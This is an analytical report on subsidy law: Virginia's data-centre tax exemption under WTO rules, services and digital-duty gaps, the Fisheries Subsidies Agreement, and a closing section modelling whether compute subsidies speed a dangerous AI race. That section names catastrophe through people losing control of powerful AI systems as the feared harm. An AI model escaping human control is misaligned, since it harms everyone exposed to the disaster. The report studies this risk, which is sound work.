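These amounts measure different things, so adding them up would be misleading. Virginia's figure is revenue lost in a single year, while the EU's is a fund that will take years to spend. The reactor loan has to be repaid. If its interest rate is one percentage point below the market rate, the benefit is only about $10 million a year.

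*US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* (Cytera, 2026) describes a shift in CHIPS Act funding from large chip plants to other parts of an AI computing system. GlobalFoundries could get up to $300 million to develop optical links that move data between processors, Kepler up to $245 million for a new type of AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for equipment that stacks and connects chips. Cytera approves of the awards partly because they avoid permanent state ownership, although the government is asking for shares in return.

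Virginia has more data centres than any other American state. Legislators first expected its sales tax exemption for them to cost about $2.1 million a year, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a research group in the state that now puts the cost for a single year at $1.9 billion. Bloomberg Tax's *Data Center Tax Breaks Divide Lawmakers in Virginia Budget Talks* (2026) gives $1.6 billion for the same year. The lower figure may leave out local taxes. Operators bought $33.2 billion of exempt equipment and software that year, and Virginia's 1 per cent local sales tax on that would have come to $332 million, roughly the difference between the two estimates.

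Virginia's Senate tried to end the exemption in 2026, and the legislature's regular session closed without a budget because of the dispute. The exemption survived, but the state approved a new tax on the electricity that data centres use, Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax* reports. The exemption runs until 2035, and operators that meet higher targets for investment and jobs can keep it until 2050, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

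Other states are harder to assess. At least 14 do not disclose how much revenue they lose to data centres, according to research by the campaign group Good Jobs First cited in Fortune (2026). Taxpayers in those states cannot find the figure, and a foreign government preparing a WTO complaint will also struggle to find it.

### Testing one tax break

Suppose a company invests $1 billion in a data centre in northern Virginia, where sales tax is 6 per cent. In the 2025 budget year, data centre operators in Virginia spent 68 per cent of their investment on equipment and software exempt from that tax. At that share, the company buys $683 million of exempt goods and saves $41 million, or 4.1 per cent of its investment. It saves again whenever it replaces its servers.

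Under Article 1 of the SCM Agreement, the tax break is a financial contribution only if the state gives up revenue that is "otherwise due". National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies Data Center Equipment Tax Exemptions* (2026) argues that the state gives up no such revenue. On this view, states almost always exempt business equipment from sales tax because the tax is meant to fall on consumers, and data centres are getting the ordinary treatment.

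That is a reasonable argument about how a sales tax should work, but a WTO panel would look at how Virginia taxes comparable businesses in practice. Virginia exempts machinery that manufacturers use directly in production, which helps the defence. But a law firm or a shop that buys a server pays the tax, and so does a company whose data centre is too small to qualify. A panel would therefore probably find that Virginia is giving up revenue. The defence would be stronger in a state that exempts nearly all business equipment.

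The exception for general infrastructure would not help Virginia, because it covers goods and services a government provides, not taxes it forgoes. It probably would not cover a substation the county built mainly for the data centre either, though there would be no subsidy if the operator paid a market price for the connection.

The tax break also has to be specific, and it probably is, because Article 2 covers subsidies limited to a group of industries as well as to a single one. Virginia's best counterargument is that the group is broad, since banks, retailers and cloud companies can all build data centres. It could also argue that its criteria are objective, since it requires an investment of at least $150 million and usually 50 new jobs. But objective criteria only protect a subsidy if they apply across the economy, and a car plant that invested $150 million would not qualify for this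 tax break.

The $41 million is therefore probably a subsidy under the SCM Agreement. But another government would find it very hard to act against it, because the agreement offers remedies only for harm to trade in goods.

### Where the rules on goods run out

Suppose the company trains an AI model in its Virginia data centre and sells access to a French bank, which would otherwise have bought from a French AI company. The French company has lost a sale to a subsidised rival, but the EU cannot impose a countervailing duty because no goods pass through customs. A complaint about serious prejudice would also fail, because the lost sales have to be sales of goods.

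A model that a customer downloads and runs on its own computers is harder to classify, because WTO members have never settled whether electronic transmissions are goods or services. Software on a disc was a good, and a complainant could argue that the same file is still a good when downloaded. Most companies that sell AI keep the model on their own servers and sell access to it, which looks much more like a service.

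The SCM Agreement covers support for computing power when it affects the goods inside a data centre. Virginia's exemption would be a prohibited subsidy if it applied only to American-made servers. China's reported electricity subsidies for data centres with domestic chips are probably prohibited too. In the cotton dispute between Brazil and the United States, the Appellate Body ruled in 2005 against American payments to textile mills and other users that bought American cotton. Although the payments went to the buyers, the requirement to buy American cotton protected American growers.

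Aid to data centres can also help chipmakers without such a condition, because it lets operators buy more chips. That alone does not make the aid a subsidy to the chipmaker. Suppose a government gives a data centre $100 million, and the data centre buys chips worth $1 billion from a local producer. If it pays $1 billion, the chipmaker receives only the market price. If it pays $1.03 billion because officials want it to support the producer, a complainant could argue that $30 million of the aid has passed to the chipmaker. The complainant would need evidence of the market price and of the officials' role, as in the Hynix cases. The redirected CHIPS Act money is easier to classify, because it goes directly to companies that make chips, equipment and materials.

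### The missing rules for services

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) came into force with the SCM Agreement in 1995. Its Article XV recognises that subsidies can distort trade in services and commits members to negotiate rules on them, but sets no deadline. A member harmed by another's subsidy can ask for consultations. The other member must give the request "sympathetic consideration" but does not have to change anything.

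Twenty years later, Sauvé and Soprana (2015), in *Learning by Not Doing*, found little progress and thought an agreement unlikely any time soon. They attributed this mainly to the growing value governments placed on their freedom to act. Governments have still not agreed on a subsidy code, and the data-centre boom has probably made one less likely, since states and countries now compete openly for the investment.

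Until members agree on a code, the main limit is the GATS rule on national treatment in Article XVII. A government must treat foreign services and suppliers no worse than its own, but only in sectors where it has promised to, and subject to any exceptions in its list of commitments. Sauvé and Soprana looked at almost 120 lists with commitments that apply to all sectors and found that more than a third limited those commitments for subsidies. The EU, for example, reserved the right to subsidise only companies established in its territory and made no promise on research subsidies.

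Suppose Norland pays 30 per cent of the cost of new data centres, but only if Norlanders own them. A cloud company from Southmark that wants to build in Norland could be entitled to the same grant if Norland has opened computer services to foreign suppliers and made no exception for subsidies. If the company serves Norland's customers from a data centre in Southmark, it is not entitled to the grant, because national treatment does not extend to suppliers located abroad, according to the WTO's guidelines on GATS commitments.

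Compute vouchers are more open to legal challenge. Sauvé and Soprana note that a subsidy to consumers may break the national treatment rule if the consumers have to buy from domestic suppliers. A voucher that startups can spend only with locally owned cloud companies would fit that description. Whether it broke the rule would depend on what the government had committed to. WTO members often have different commitments for computer services and telecoms services, and they disagree about which category includes cloud computing.

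National treatment does not limit the size of a subsidy. Norland could pay for every data centre in the country as long as foreign-owned ones qualified on equal terms. Many incentives already meet that condition because they are meant to attract foreign companies. The rule also would not stop a government from buying a supercomputer for its own researchers, since national treatment under the GATS does not apply to services that governments buy for their own purposes.

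### The end of the ban on digital duties

From 1998 WTO members repeatedly promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The promise lapsed in March 2026 at a ministerial conference in Cameroon. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members supported. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) describes a narrower disagreement, with both countries willing to extend the promise for two years. In May Turkey said it would not block a temporary extension, but the WTO's General Council made no decision in October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

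In theory, a government could now charge customs duties on foreign AI services without first proving a subsidy or injury. Suppose a bank pays $1 million a year for a foreign AI service whose supplier receives subsidies worth 2 per cent of its sales. If the service were a good, a countervailing duty could be at most $20,000. An ordinary customs duty of 10 per cent would be $100,000.

The lapse changes less than this suggests. The ban was a political promise that no one could enforce through WTO dispute settlement, and members never agreed on what it covered. Jose sets out three readings:

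- Some developing countries said it protected only the signal, so a government could still tax the film or software that the signal carried.
- Much of the academic literature applied it to products that had once been physical, such as books, music and software.
- The EU, Japan and others applied it to the signal and everything sent over it, which could include data hosting and digital applications.

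Only on the broadest reading did the ban clearly cover access to an AI model.

The GATS also requires a member to treat similar services from all other members alike, so a duty aimed only at countries that subsidise AI would probably be unlawful. A duty on all foreign AI services could breach the national treatment rule if the government had made a commitment in that sector. Jose also reports that 67 members have agreed to keep transmissions between them duty-free, and that a group of 23 made a similar promise from May. The larger group wants the WTO to adopt its agreement formally, but other members are blocking this (Trade β Blog, *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’*, 2026).

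The duty would also be hard to collect. A company might train a model in Virginia, run it in Ireland and sell access through a subsidiary in Singapore. Customs officers would have to decide which country the service came from, when it was imported and what it was worth. A tax on all sales of AI services, foreign and domestic, would be much easier to collect, but it would not offset a foreign subsidy.

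### When another country pays

China lent Senegal most of the money for a national data centre that opened in 2021 with equipment from Huawei. Under a 2025 trade deal, Japan promised $550 billion in investment, loans and guarantees for projects in the United States, and AI is one of the intended sectors. The SCM Agreement does not make clear whose subsidy it is when one government finances a project in another's territory.

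The EU has tried to answer this question for factories. In 2020 it imposed countervailing duties on glass fibre products from Jushi and Hengshi, two Chinese-owned companies in Egypt with factories in an industrial zone near Suez that China and Egypt had developed together. Jushi had received $200 million in loans from two Chinese state banks and another $260 million from its Chinese parent. The Commission treated the cheap Chinese finance as an Egyptian subsidy because Egypt had helped set up the zone and had endorsed the support.

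The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, rejected the companies' challenge in *Hengshi Egypt Fiberglass Fabrics and Jushi Egypt for Fiberglass Industry v Commission* (2024). It held that a country can "grant" another government's money by allowing companies in practice to benefit from it, provided the country's own conduct played a decisive role in their getting the money. The court was interpreting EU law but tried to read it consistently with the SCM Agreement. The WTO had not yet ruled on the question.

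A WTO panel took a different view in October 2025 in DS616, a case about EU duties on stainless steel from Indonesia. The Commission had found that Indonesia made Chinese financial support a condition of access to its nickel ore, and concluded that Indonesia had "induced" China to provide that support. The panel replied that Article 1 contains a complete list of financial contributions, which includes directing a private body to provide money but not persuading another government to do so. It therefore found that the EU had broken the agreement.

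The ruling is narrow. The panel did not rule out that one government's money could count as another's in different circumstances. It also left open whether an importing country could treat the money as a Chinese subsidy and impose a duty on that basis. Indonesia itself accepted that another member might be able to challenge China directly. The United States had urged the panel to avoid creating a loophole, arguing in USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2024) that a country should not lose the right to impose a duty simply because a different government had paid.

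Indonesia's victory has had no practical effect, because the EU appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, and Indonesia is not part of the interim appeal arrangement. Fourinta (2026) notes in *DS616* that the EU still charges the full 21.4 per cent duty, including 7.92 percentage points for the Chinese finance. Fourinta advises Indonesia's trade ministry, but the criticism is fair.

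The EU has since relied on its own appeal to keep the Egyptian duties. When Egypt cited the Indonesian ruling, the European Commission replied in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1928* (2026) that the ruling was not a relevant precedent because the Commission had appealed it. The EU has criticised the United States for blocking appeals, but it benefits from the blockage in this case.

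The EU would find it harder to act against subsidised data centres abroad than against these factories. The factories' glass fibre and steel arrived at European ports, where the EU could charge a duty. If China pays for a data centre in Egypt that sells AI services to Europe, the EU has no shipment on which to charge a duty, even if it can show that the subsidy came from China.

If a Chinese state bank gives a foreign buyer a cheap loan that it must spend on Chinese servers, the loan supports exports of goods and could be a prohibited export subsidy. However, the SCM Agreement makes an exception for export credits that follow certain internationally agreed interest-rate terms. A rival server maker would have a better case against the loan than a rival cloud company would.

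The EU has also adopted a law that avoids both gaps, the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, which has applied since July 2023. It covers services, and the Commission does not have to show that anything was imported or decide whether one country granted the subsidy on another's behalf. In September 2024 the Commission let e&, a telecoms group from the United Arab Emirates, buy several European networks after it agreed to give up an unlimited state guarantee. The Commission could in principle investigate a subsidised AI company that does business in Europe. But the law protects competition in the EU market, so it would not help a European company that lost customers in Brazil.

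### How public money compares with private spending

In early 2026 Amazon forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Most of this roughly $500 billion is for data centres and their chips, though some pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. At that rate, the three companies would take about 15 hours to spend as much as the redirected CHIPS Act awards, and Amazon alone would take about six weeks to spend the equivalent of the EU's gigafactory fund.

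The public and private figures for Virginia are easier to compare because they cover the same place and year. Operators reported $48.6 billion of investment in the 2025 budget year, and the exemption was worth between 3.3 and 3.9 per cent of that. In the earlier CHIPS Act example, subsidies covered 47 per cent of the cost of the chip plant. While Virginia's legislators were debating whether to repeal the exemption, the Republican state senator Richard Stuart predicted that repeal "ain't going to slow this train down one iota", as Fortune (2026) reported. He may be right about the industry as a whole, though a few per cent could still decide which state gets a particular data centre.

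These comparisons leave out general tax rules, which may be worth as much as the targeted support. Since 2025 American companies can again deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the first year. A company that buys $10 billion of servers saves $2.1 billion in tax immediately, instead of $420 million a year for five years. At 8 per cent interest, getting the money earlier is worth about $290 million, or 2.9 per cent of the purchase, which is not far below the rate of support from Virginia's exemption. But any company that buys equipment can use the deduction, so it is probably not specific, in which case the SCM Agreement would not restrict it even if data centres sold goods.

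Public money matters more where private investors are less willing to pay. The EU created its gigafactory fund because European companies were not building computing centres on that scale, though it still expects private partners to cover most of the cost. A university group that trains its models on JUPITER may have no affordable commercial alternative. In China, the division between public and private spending is uncertain because state-owned telecoms companies build many of the data centres and state banks lend to the private ones.

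## The Fisheries Subsidies Agreement: a ban based on harm to a shared resource

The WTO's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies bans certain subsidies because they help to deplete fish stocks that countries share, whereas the SCM Agreement protects its members' trade.

The fisheries agreement uses the SCM Agreement's procedure for export and local-content subsidies, so a government can challenge a banned fishing subsidy without showing "adverse effects" on its own economy (Mazzotti 2022).

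WTO members began negotiating in 2001 and adopted the agreement in June 2022, after dropping its most ambitious part. It came into force on 15 September 2025, once two-thirds of members had ratified it.

### Why subsidies matter so much in fishing

A subsidised chip plant adds to the world's supply of chips, but a subsidised fishing boat may add nothing to the supply of fish in the long run. Boats compete for a limited stock, and if they catch too many fish, too few are left to breed. The world's wild catch has stayed between 86 and 94 million tonnes a year since the late 1980s, according to *SOFIA 2026* (2026), a report from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

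The share of marine stocks that are overfished rose from 10 per cent in the mid-1970s to 37.6 per cent in 2023. Gresser (2026), in *The WTO's 'Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies' will mark its first anniversary*, takes these figures from the same FAO report. MSC (2026), which certifies sustainable fisheries, notes that the FAO has changed its method and now covers more stocks. The small increase since the previous report is therefore uncertain, but that report had already put the share at 35.5 per cent.

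Governments gave the fishing industry about $35.4 billion in 2018, according to *Updated estimates and analysis of global fisheries subsidies* (Mallory, Sumaila and colleagues, 2019). About $22.2 billion (63 per cent) of this increased the capacity to fish, for example by paying for fuel or new boats. A 2025 review, *The costs of subsidies and externalities of economic activities driving nature decline*, also cites a much higher estimate of $55 billion in total for 2023. China, the EU, the United States, South Korea and Japan accounted for almost three-fifths of the 2018 total, so an agreement that restrained these five would cover most of the money.

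Suppose a trawler costs $5 million a year to run and catches fish worth $4.8 million. Without support, it loses $200,000 and its owner has good reason to leave it in port. With $500,000 of fuel aid, it makes a $300,000 profit and keeps fishing.

Many boats seem to be in this position, at least on the high seas, the waters beyond any country's control. High-seas fishing cost between $6.2 billion and $8 billion in 2014, and its overall result was between a loss of $364 million and a profit of $1.4 billion, according to the University of Western Australia (2018), whose researchers took part in the study. Without large subsidies, fishing would have been unprofitable in up to 54 per cent of the area fished. Low wages also keep some of these fleets going, and some owners would respond to a subsidy cut by fishing less or elsewhere rather than giving up. Still, the estimate is good evidence that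 withdrawing subsidies can keep boats off the water.

The high seas provide only about 6 per cent of the world's marine catch, according to *SubsidyExplorer*, a paper on a tool for modelling subsidy reform. Most of the fish that a ban could protect are in national waters.

### The three bans

The agreement uses the SCM Agreement's definition of a subsidy and applies only to specific subsidies for catching wild fish at sea. It excludes fish farming, inland fishing and payments between governments for access to fishing waters. It attributes a subsidy to the government that grants it, whatever flag the vessel flies, so a government cannot escape the rules by supporting boats registered abroad. The full text is in the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol amending the Marrakesh Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* (2023).

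| | Article 3: illegal fishing | Article 4: overfished stocks | Article 5: unregulated high seas |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off the ban | A final finding that a vessel or its operator fished illegally | Recognition that a stock is overfished | Fishing outside national waters and outside the remit of any regional fisheries organisation |
| Who makes the finding | The country whose waters or flag are involved, or a regional organisation | The country whose waters are involved, or a regional organisation | Nobody, since the location is enough |
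| Main exceptions | Developing countries' subsidies for fishing in their own waters, until September 2027 | The same, plus any subsidy if measures are in place to rebuild the stock | Relief after a natural disaster |

Article 3 covers "illegal, unreported and unregulated" fishing, which includes fishing without a licence, hiding a catch and ignoring conservation rules. Any of the three kinds of authority in the table can trigger the ban on its own. A coastal country's finding counts only if it is based on relevant facts and the country has followed certain steps. It must tell the flag country and, if known, the subsidising country about the investigation or the vessel's detention, give them a chance to exchange information, and notify them of the result. A country that merely has a suspicious vessel in its port cannot trigger the ban, but it can pass on its evidence, and the subsidising government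 must give that evidence "due regard".

Under Article 4, a country or regional organisation must use the best scientific evidence available to it when deciding whether a stock is overfished. The exception for rebuilding stocks is broad because the subsidy itself need not help the stock recover. The text also accepts "other measures" for that purpose, such as catch limits. The same country or organisation decides what stock level counts as sustainable.

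Regional fisheries management organisations are bodies through which governments jointly manage fishing in a particular area, often only for certain species. Article 5 applies where no such organisation has authority. The best-known example is the squid fishery just outside Argentina's waters. The article also calls for "special care" when governments subsidise foreign-flagged vessels or the fishing of stocks whose condition is unknown, but this wording is too vague to enforce easily.

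The exception for disaster relief allows aid that is limited in time and area, and a government may restore a fleet only to its size before the disaster. The exception does not override the bans in Articles 3 and 4.

### One trawler under the rules

Suppose Norland, the invented country from the chip examples, pays the trawler its $500,000 a year from a fund reserved for fishing boats. In March, inspectors from neighbouring Southmark catch the trawler fishing in their waters without a licence. Southmark notifies Norland and considers the information Norland sends back. Norland may keep paying in the meantime.

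In September Southmark makes its final finding and bars the trawler from its waters for two years. Norland must now stop the fuel aid for at least as long, which costs the owner $1 million. If a regional organisation also blacklists the trawler for five years, the aid must stop for at least that long, at a cost of $2.5 million. Norland cannot ignore the finding just because it disagrees, though it could object that Southmark skipped a required step.

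If Southmark had only fined the owner, and the owner had paid immediately, the minimum would be much less clear. Norland would have to consider how serious the offence was and whether it was the trawler's first, but it could choose a short suspension.

When the suspension ends, the trawler returns with a licence to catch hake. Southmark then declares its hake overfished. Norland must stop subsidizing the hake fishing unless measures are in place to rebuild the stock. If Southmark has cut its hake quotas under a recovery plan, Norland can probably keep paying for the trawler's fuel, even though cheaper fuel does not help the stock recover.

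The trawler next moves to the high seas. Where a regional organisation manages the fishing, Norland may subsidise the trawler unless the organisation finds that the stock is overfished or that the trawler has broken the fishing rules. If the trawler moves to an area without such an organisation, the subsidy becomes unlawful even if fish are plentiful there.

It is less clear what happens if the trawler spends only a tenth of its year in that area. Article 5 bans subsidies for the fishing, not for the vessel, so Norland might argue that it has to withhold only $50,000. The share of time used as a cutoff can matter a lot. *SubsidyExplorer* counted 2,144 vessels that spent at least 95 per cent of their fishing time on the high seas in 2018, but 4,075 that spent at least 5 per cent there.

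### Subsidies for bigger fleets

The agreement never stopped Norland from paying for the trawler to be there. An earlier draft banned subsidies that contribute to overcapacity or overfishing and listed nine types. Ministers removed that article in 2022 to get a deal and replaced it with the ban on subsidies for fishing on the unregulated high seas, which was originally a secondary paragraph. In *The WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsides*, Lee and Reinert (2026) call the result a significant weakness. They also note that the draft covered fuel subsidies that are not specific to fishing, such as a tax break on diesel for many industries, but the final text does not.

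Governments can also keep paying fleets to fish in other countries' waters. China, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan spent about $1.5 billion on harmful support for distant-water fishing in 2018, according to Holl Buhl and Jungwiwattanaporn's *World Trade Organization Members*.

The Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), an American foundation that campaigned for the agreement, replies that the bans apply to any kind of subsidy, including capacity-enhancing ones, once a trigger is met. That is correct, and Norland's fuel aid is an example. But the trigger is often met late. Suppose a hake stock of 100,000 tonnes counts as overfished below 40,000, and fleets catch 10,000 tonnes a year more than the stock can replace. Governments can subsidise that fishing for six years before Article 4 applies. By then they may also have paid for boats that the owners will press to keep using.

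The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific trade agreement, has a provision that corresponds in many respects to Articles 3 and 4 of the WTO agreement, as Auld, Del Savio and Feris (2024) note in *An Environmental Agreement in a Trade Court*. IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, therefore overstates the difference when it defends the WTO agreement as going far beyond anything in regional or bilateral deals. The WTO agreement's main advantage is that it binds far more countries, including China, the largest subsidiser.

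### Countries as judges of their own stocks

Article 4 works best when one country decides whether a stock is overfished and another pays the subsidy. Southmark loses nothing by declaring its hake overfished if the declaration cuts off Norland's aid. But if Southmark subsidises its own hake boats, the same declaration could cut off its own aid. It might then prefer not to examine the stock too closely, and the duty to use the best evidence "available" gives it little reason to collect more.

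Article 3 has a similar gap, since a footnote makes clear that no government has to investigate illegal fishing. Naidu, in an October 2025 brief for the South Centre, expects domestic politics to discourage the big subsidisers from making findings that would cost their fleets money. Naidu also warns that poorer countries with little equipment for monitoring the sea may catch small-scale fishers but miss industrial fleets.

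Many governments had wanted a plain list of banned subsidies instead. A list would be much easier to apply, because a complainant would have to prove only the terms of the payment, not the state of the fish stock. But it would also ban some harmless support for well-managed fisheries. Naidu counters that conditions based on the state of the stock favour rich countries, which can afford the science needed to justify their subsidies.

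The agreement's greatest strength is that governments other than the one paying the subsidy can also make the findings that trigger the ban. A small coastal country can therefore, in principle, cut off a foreign fleet's subsidies. It may hesitate, however, because many coastal developing countries sell fishing rights to the governments that pay the largest subsidies.

### Who would bring a case?

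A country can win a fisheries case without proving lost sales, but it still needs a reason to bring one. Overfishing slightly harms many countries over many years. Auld and colleagues argue that few of them will spend money and goodwill on a complaint when they would gain so little directly.

Trade harm may also matter when a winning country wants to retaliate. In an aircraft case in 2000 and a tax case in 2002, arbitrators based the limit on retaliation on the size of the prohibited subsidy, and in 2003 they allowed Brazil to retaliate for 120 per cent of a Canadian subsidy. But in the 2009 arbitration over American cotton, the arbitrator considered the effect on the complainant's trade. If Norland refused to stop its $500,000 payment, the older approach would let Southmark retaliate for at least that amount each year. Under the cotton approach, if Southmark's fishers had lost only $50,000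 in sales, the limit might be close to $50,000, and a country that had lost no sales might not be allowed to retaliate at all.

Auld and colleagues also worry that Southmark would have to retaliate under the fisheries agreement by lifting its own ban on harmful subsidies, which would be absurd. This seems less of a problem, because the WTO's dispute rules treat all the agreements on goods as one for retaliation, so Southmark could raise ordinary tariffs instead. Their suggestion that several countries retaliate together better addresses the real difficulty, although it is uncertain whether WTO law permits this.

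Norland could also block a panel ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which is unable to hear cases, unless both countries belonged to the interim appeal arrangement. And a panel cannot decide a claim that depends on who owns a stretch of sea, which rules out many cases from disputed waters.

Governments may still comply without being sued. Article 3 requires them to have laws or procedures that stop payments to vessels found fishing illegally, so a fisheries ministry may cut off the money routinely. Governments must also report what kinds of fishing they subsidise and, "to the extent possible", the state of the stock and the names of the vessels. These reports could give campaigners and rival fleets the kind of evidence that is usually missing for chip subsidies.

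### The first year

The agreement's main visible effect so far is reporting by members. By the end of October 2026, 28 members, counting the EU as one, had submitted 78 notifications, according to the WTO's *Members review 34 notifications, share experiences at Fisheries Subsidies Committee* (2026). At its meeting that month, the committee reviewed lists of illegal fishing vessels and operators from 11 members, including China, Canada and the United Kingdom. A fund for poorer countries had approved 43 grants worth about $5.1 million.

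The WTO does not mention any subsidy that a government has withdrawn because of the agreement. It is too early to expect a measurable effect on fish stocks, for which the latest figures are from 2023. Developing countries' exemptions for their own waters also last until September 2027.

The *Vladivostok 2000*, a ship Gresser describes, shows what the agreement might change. The Russian vessel, thought to be the world's largest fishing ship, has been blacklisted for illegal fishing since 2014, yet a tracking site showed it in the Bering Sea in September 2026. Russia has ratified the agreement, so if a regional organisation still lists the ship, the agreement bars Russia from subsidising its fishing. The ship may still keep operating if it can make money without subsidies.

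Another 42 members have not ratified the agreement and are not bound by it. They account for almost 20 per cent of the world's sea catch, according to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete, detailed* (2026). Indonesia, the second-largest fishing country, is one of them.

### The clause that could end the agreement

Article 12 ends the agreement automatically if members do not adopt "comprehensive disciplines" within four years of its entry into force, by mid-September 2029. No other WTO agreement on goods has such a clause. The General Council, which represents all members, can decide to keep the agreement in force.

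The clause puts pressure only on governments that want to keep the existing bans. Members normally decide by consensus, so one government could block both the wider rules and a decision to continue without them. India objected to the draft of the wider rules in 2024, and the United States refused in September 2025 to negotiate from it. Indonesia argues that the talks violate the law of the sea.

Members could still save the agreement fairly easily. According to the South Centre brief, they only have to adopt the new rules by the deadline, not ratify them. Article 12 also omits the word "effective", which appeared alongside "comprehensive" in the original mandate, so a broad but weak package might be enough. Naidu nevertheless considers termination clauses a useful safeguard against a partial deal becoming permanent.

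After a year's break, members held two weeks of exploratory talks in the autumn of 2026 and planned a third week before the end of the year. Formal negotiations are due to resume in 2027, and the chair expects subsidies for distant-water fleets to take up much of the time. The next ministerial conference will probably be in 2028, and on the usual two-year schedule it would be the last before the deadline.

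## Does subsidising computing power make an AI race more dangerous?

Decades of catch records and stock surveys support the case against fishing subsidies. There is much less evidence about AI racing subsidies, meaning public support that speeds the development of the most capable AI systems. The feared harm is a catastrophe, such as people losing control of a powerful system, and there are no past cases to study. Most of the evidence comes from economic models, whose results depend heavily on their assumptions.

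### A subsidy game

Suppose Norland and Southmark can each spend $10 billion subsidising AI compute for their developers. If only one does, it takes business and strategic advantage worth $30 billion from the other. Each subsidy also adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a disaster that would cost each country $1 trillion, so it adds an expected loss of $10 billion for each country. The table shows each country's gain or loss in billions of dollars under these invented figures, with Norland's first.

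| | Southmark subsidises | Southmark does not |
|---|---|---|
| Norland subsidises | −30, −30 | +10, −40 |
| Norland does not | −40, +10 | 0, 0 |

Norland does better by subsidising, whatever Southmark does, and the same is true of Southmark. So both subsidise, and each ends up $30 billion worse off than under a mutual limit. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Without the risk of disaster, each would still lose $10 billion, as in the ordinary subsidy contest that Grossman and Sykes describe. The disaster risk therefore triples the gain from a limit, and it also falls on countries that take no part in the race.

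The dilemma disappears if the effect on risk is different. If each subsidy added more than 2 percentage points to the risk, a country would lose by subsidising even if the other did not, and neither would need a treaty to stop. If each subsidy lowered the risk by 1 point, perhaps because it paid for safety work, both countries would gain $10 billion by subsidising, and a ban would hurt them.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar pattern in a model of two companies that can change speed at any time. At low risk both race, and at high risk racing stops being an equilibrium. In between, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies the idea to countries and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium. But governments would have to agree that the risk is high. A model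 from RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until countries can use common knowledge of the risks to coordinate.

### When cheaper compute lowers safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, examine whether cheaper compute raises or lowers the risk. In their model, developers buy compute and divide it between improving performance and improving safety. Better performance gives a developer a better chance of winning a prize, but a disaster hurts everyone. Two equations describe what the compute achieves:

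p = B·X_p^β

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

- p is performance, and s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. Odds of 9 mean a 90 per cent chance of safety.
- X_p and X_s are the amounts of compute that go to performance and safety.
- B and A measure how productive the developer is at each.
- β and α measure how well each kind of work responds to more compute. At 0.5, four times the compute doubles the result.
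- θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves.

If a developer doubles both X_p and X_s, performance rises by a factor of 2^β. The extra safety work multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by 2^α, but the better performance divides them by 2^(θβ). Together, these effects multiply the odds by 2^(α − θβ), so the odds fall if θ > α/β. When α and β are both 0.5, they fall if θ is above 1.

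| Effect of doubling both kinds of compute | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of avoiding disaster, multiplied by | 1.19 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Disaster risk from one developer, if it was 10 per cent | 8.5 per cent | 10 per cent | 11.7 per cent |
| Increase in safety compute that would keep the risk at 10 per cent | 1.4 times | 2 times | 2.8 times |

Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are identical, a higher compute price raises safety only if θ > α/β. A subsidy for every developer acts as a price cut, so it lowers safety under the same condition. The equations give a reason for this result but do not prove it, because developers also change how they divide their compute when the price changes. The researchers therefore solved the model on a computer for many combinations of values, and the rule held.

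Nobody knows the true value of θ. Jensen and colleagues think a strong conflict between safety and performance is probably more likely. They cite a 2022 finding that language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improve similarly as they get larger. That is mildly encouraging, but giving harmless answers in conversation is very different from staying under human control.

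When only one developer in the model receives a subsidy and its rival pays the full price for compute, a small subsidy makes disaster more likely unless θ is low. A very large subsidy makes disaster less likely, and the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 per cent as the favoured developer's compute becomes nearly free. The rival can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can concentrate on safety.

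This result should give governments little reassurance. It assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If better performance is valuable in itself, a developer with no serious rival may still rush to improve it. The subsidy would also have to be far larger than what competitors spend, and American technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. And if Norland and Southmark each subsidise their own developer, neither developer gets the commanding lead that makes a large subsidy safe.

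When θ is fairly high, subsidising the more productive developer is safer than helping a weaker one catch up, because a wider lead reduces the pressure on the leader to cut corners. When θ is higher still, the safest option is to subsidise nobody.

### Three labs in a hurry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds timing to the analysis by modelling three labs that race from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months. A common rule that set every lab's research effort to maximise their joint payoff would lengthen it to 69 months. The extra time would let safety knowledge build up before the most dangerous stage, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 per cent to 6 per cent.

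The three labs race because a head start improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize. A catastrophe would wipe out all three labs' stakes, but each lab counts only its own loss. A common rule for all three would take all three losses into account and leave each lab's chance of winning unchanged. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if it removes 33 times as much risk as the common rule would require.

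If only one lab adopts the common rule's pace, its rivals reduce the share of compute they spend on capability research only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a drop 27 per cent as large as the one from a rule that binds every lab.

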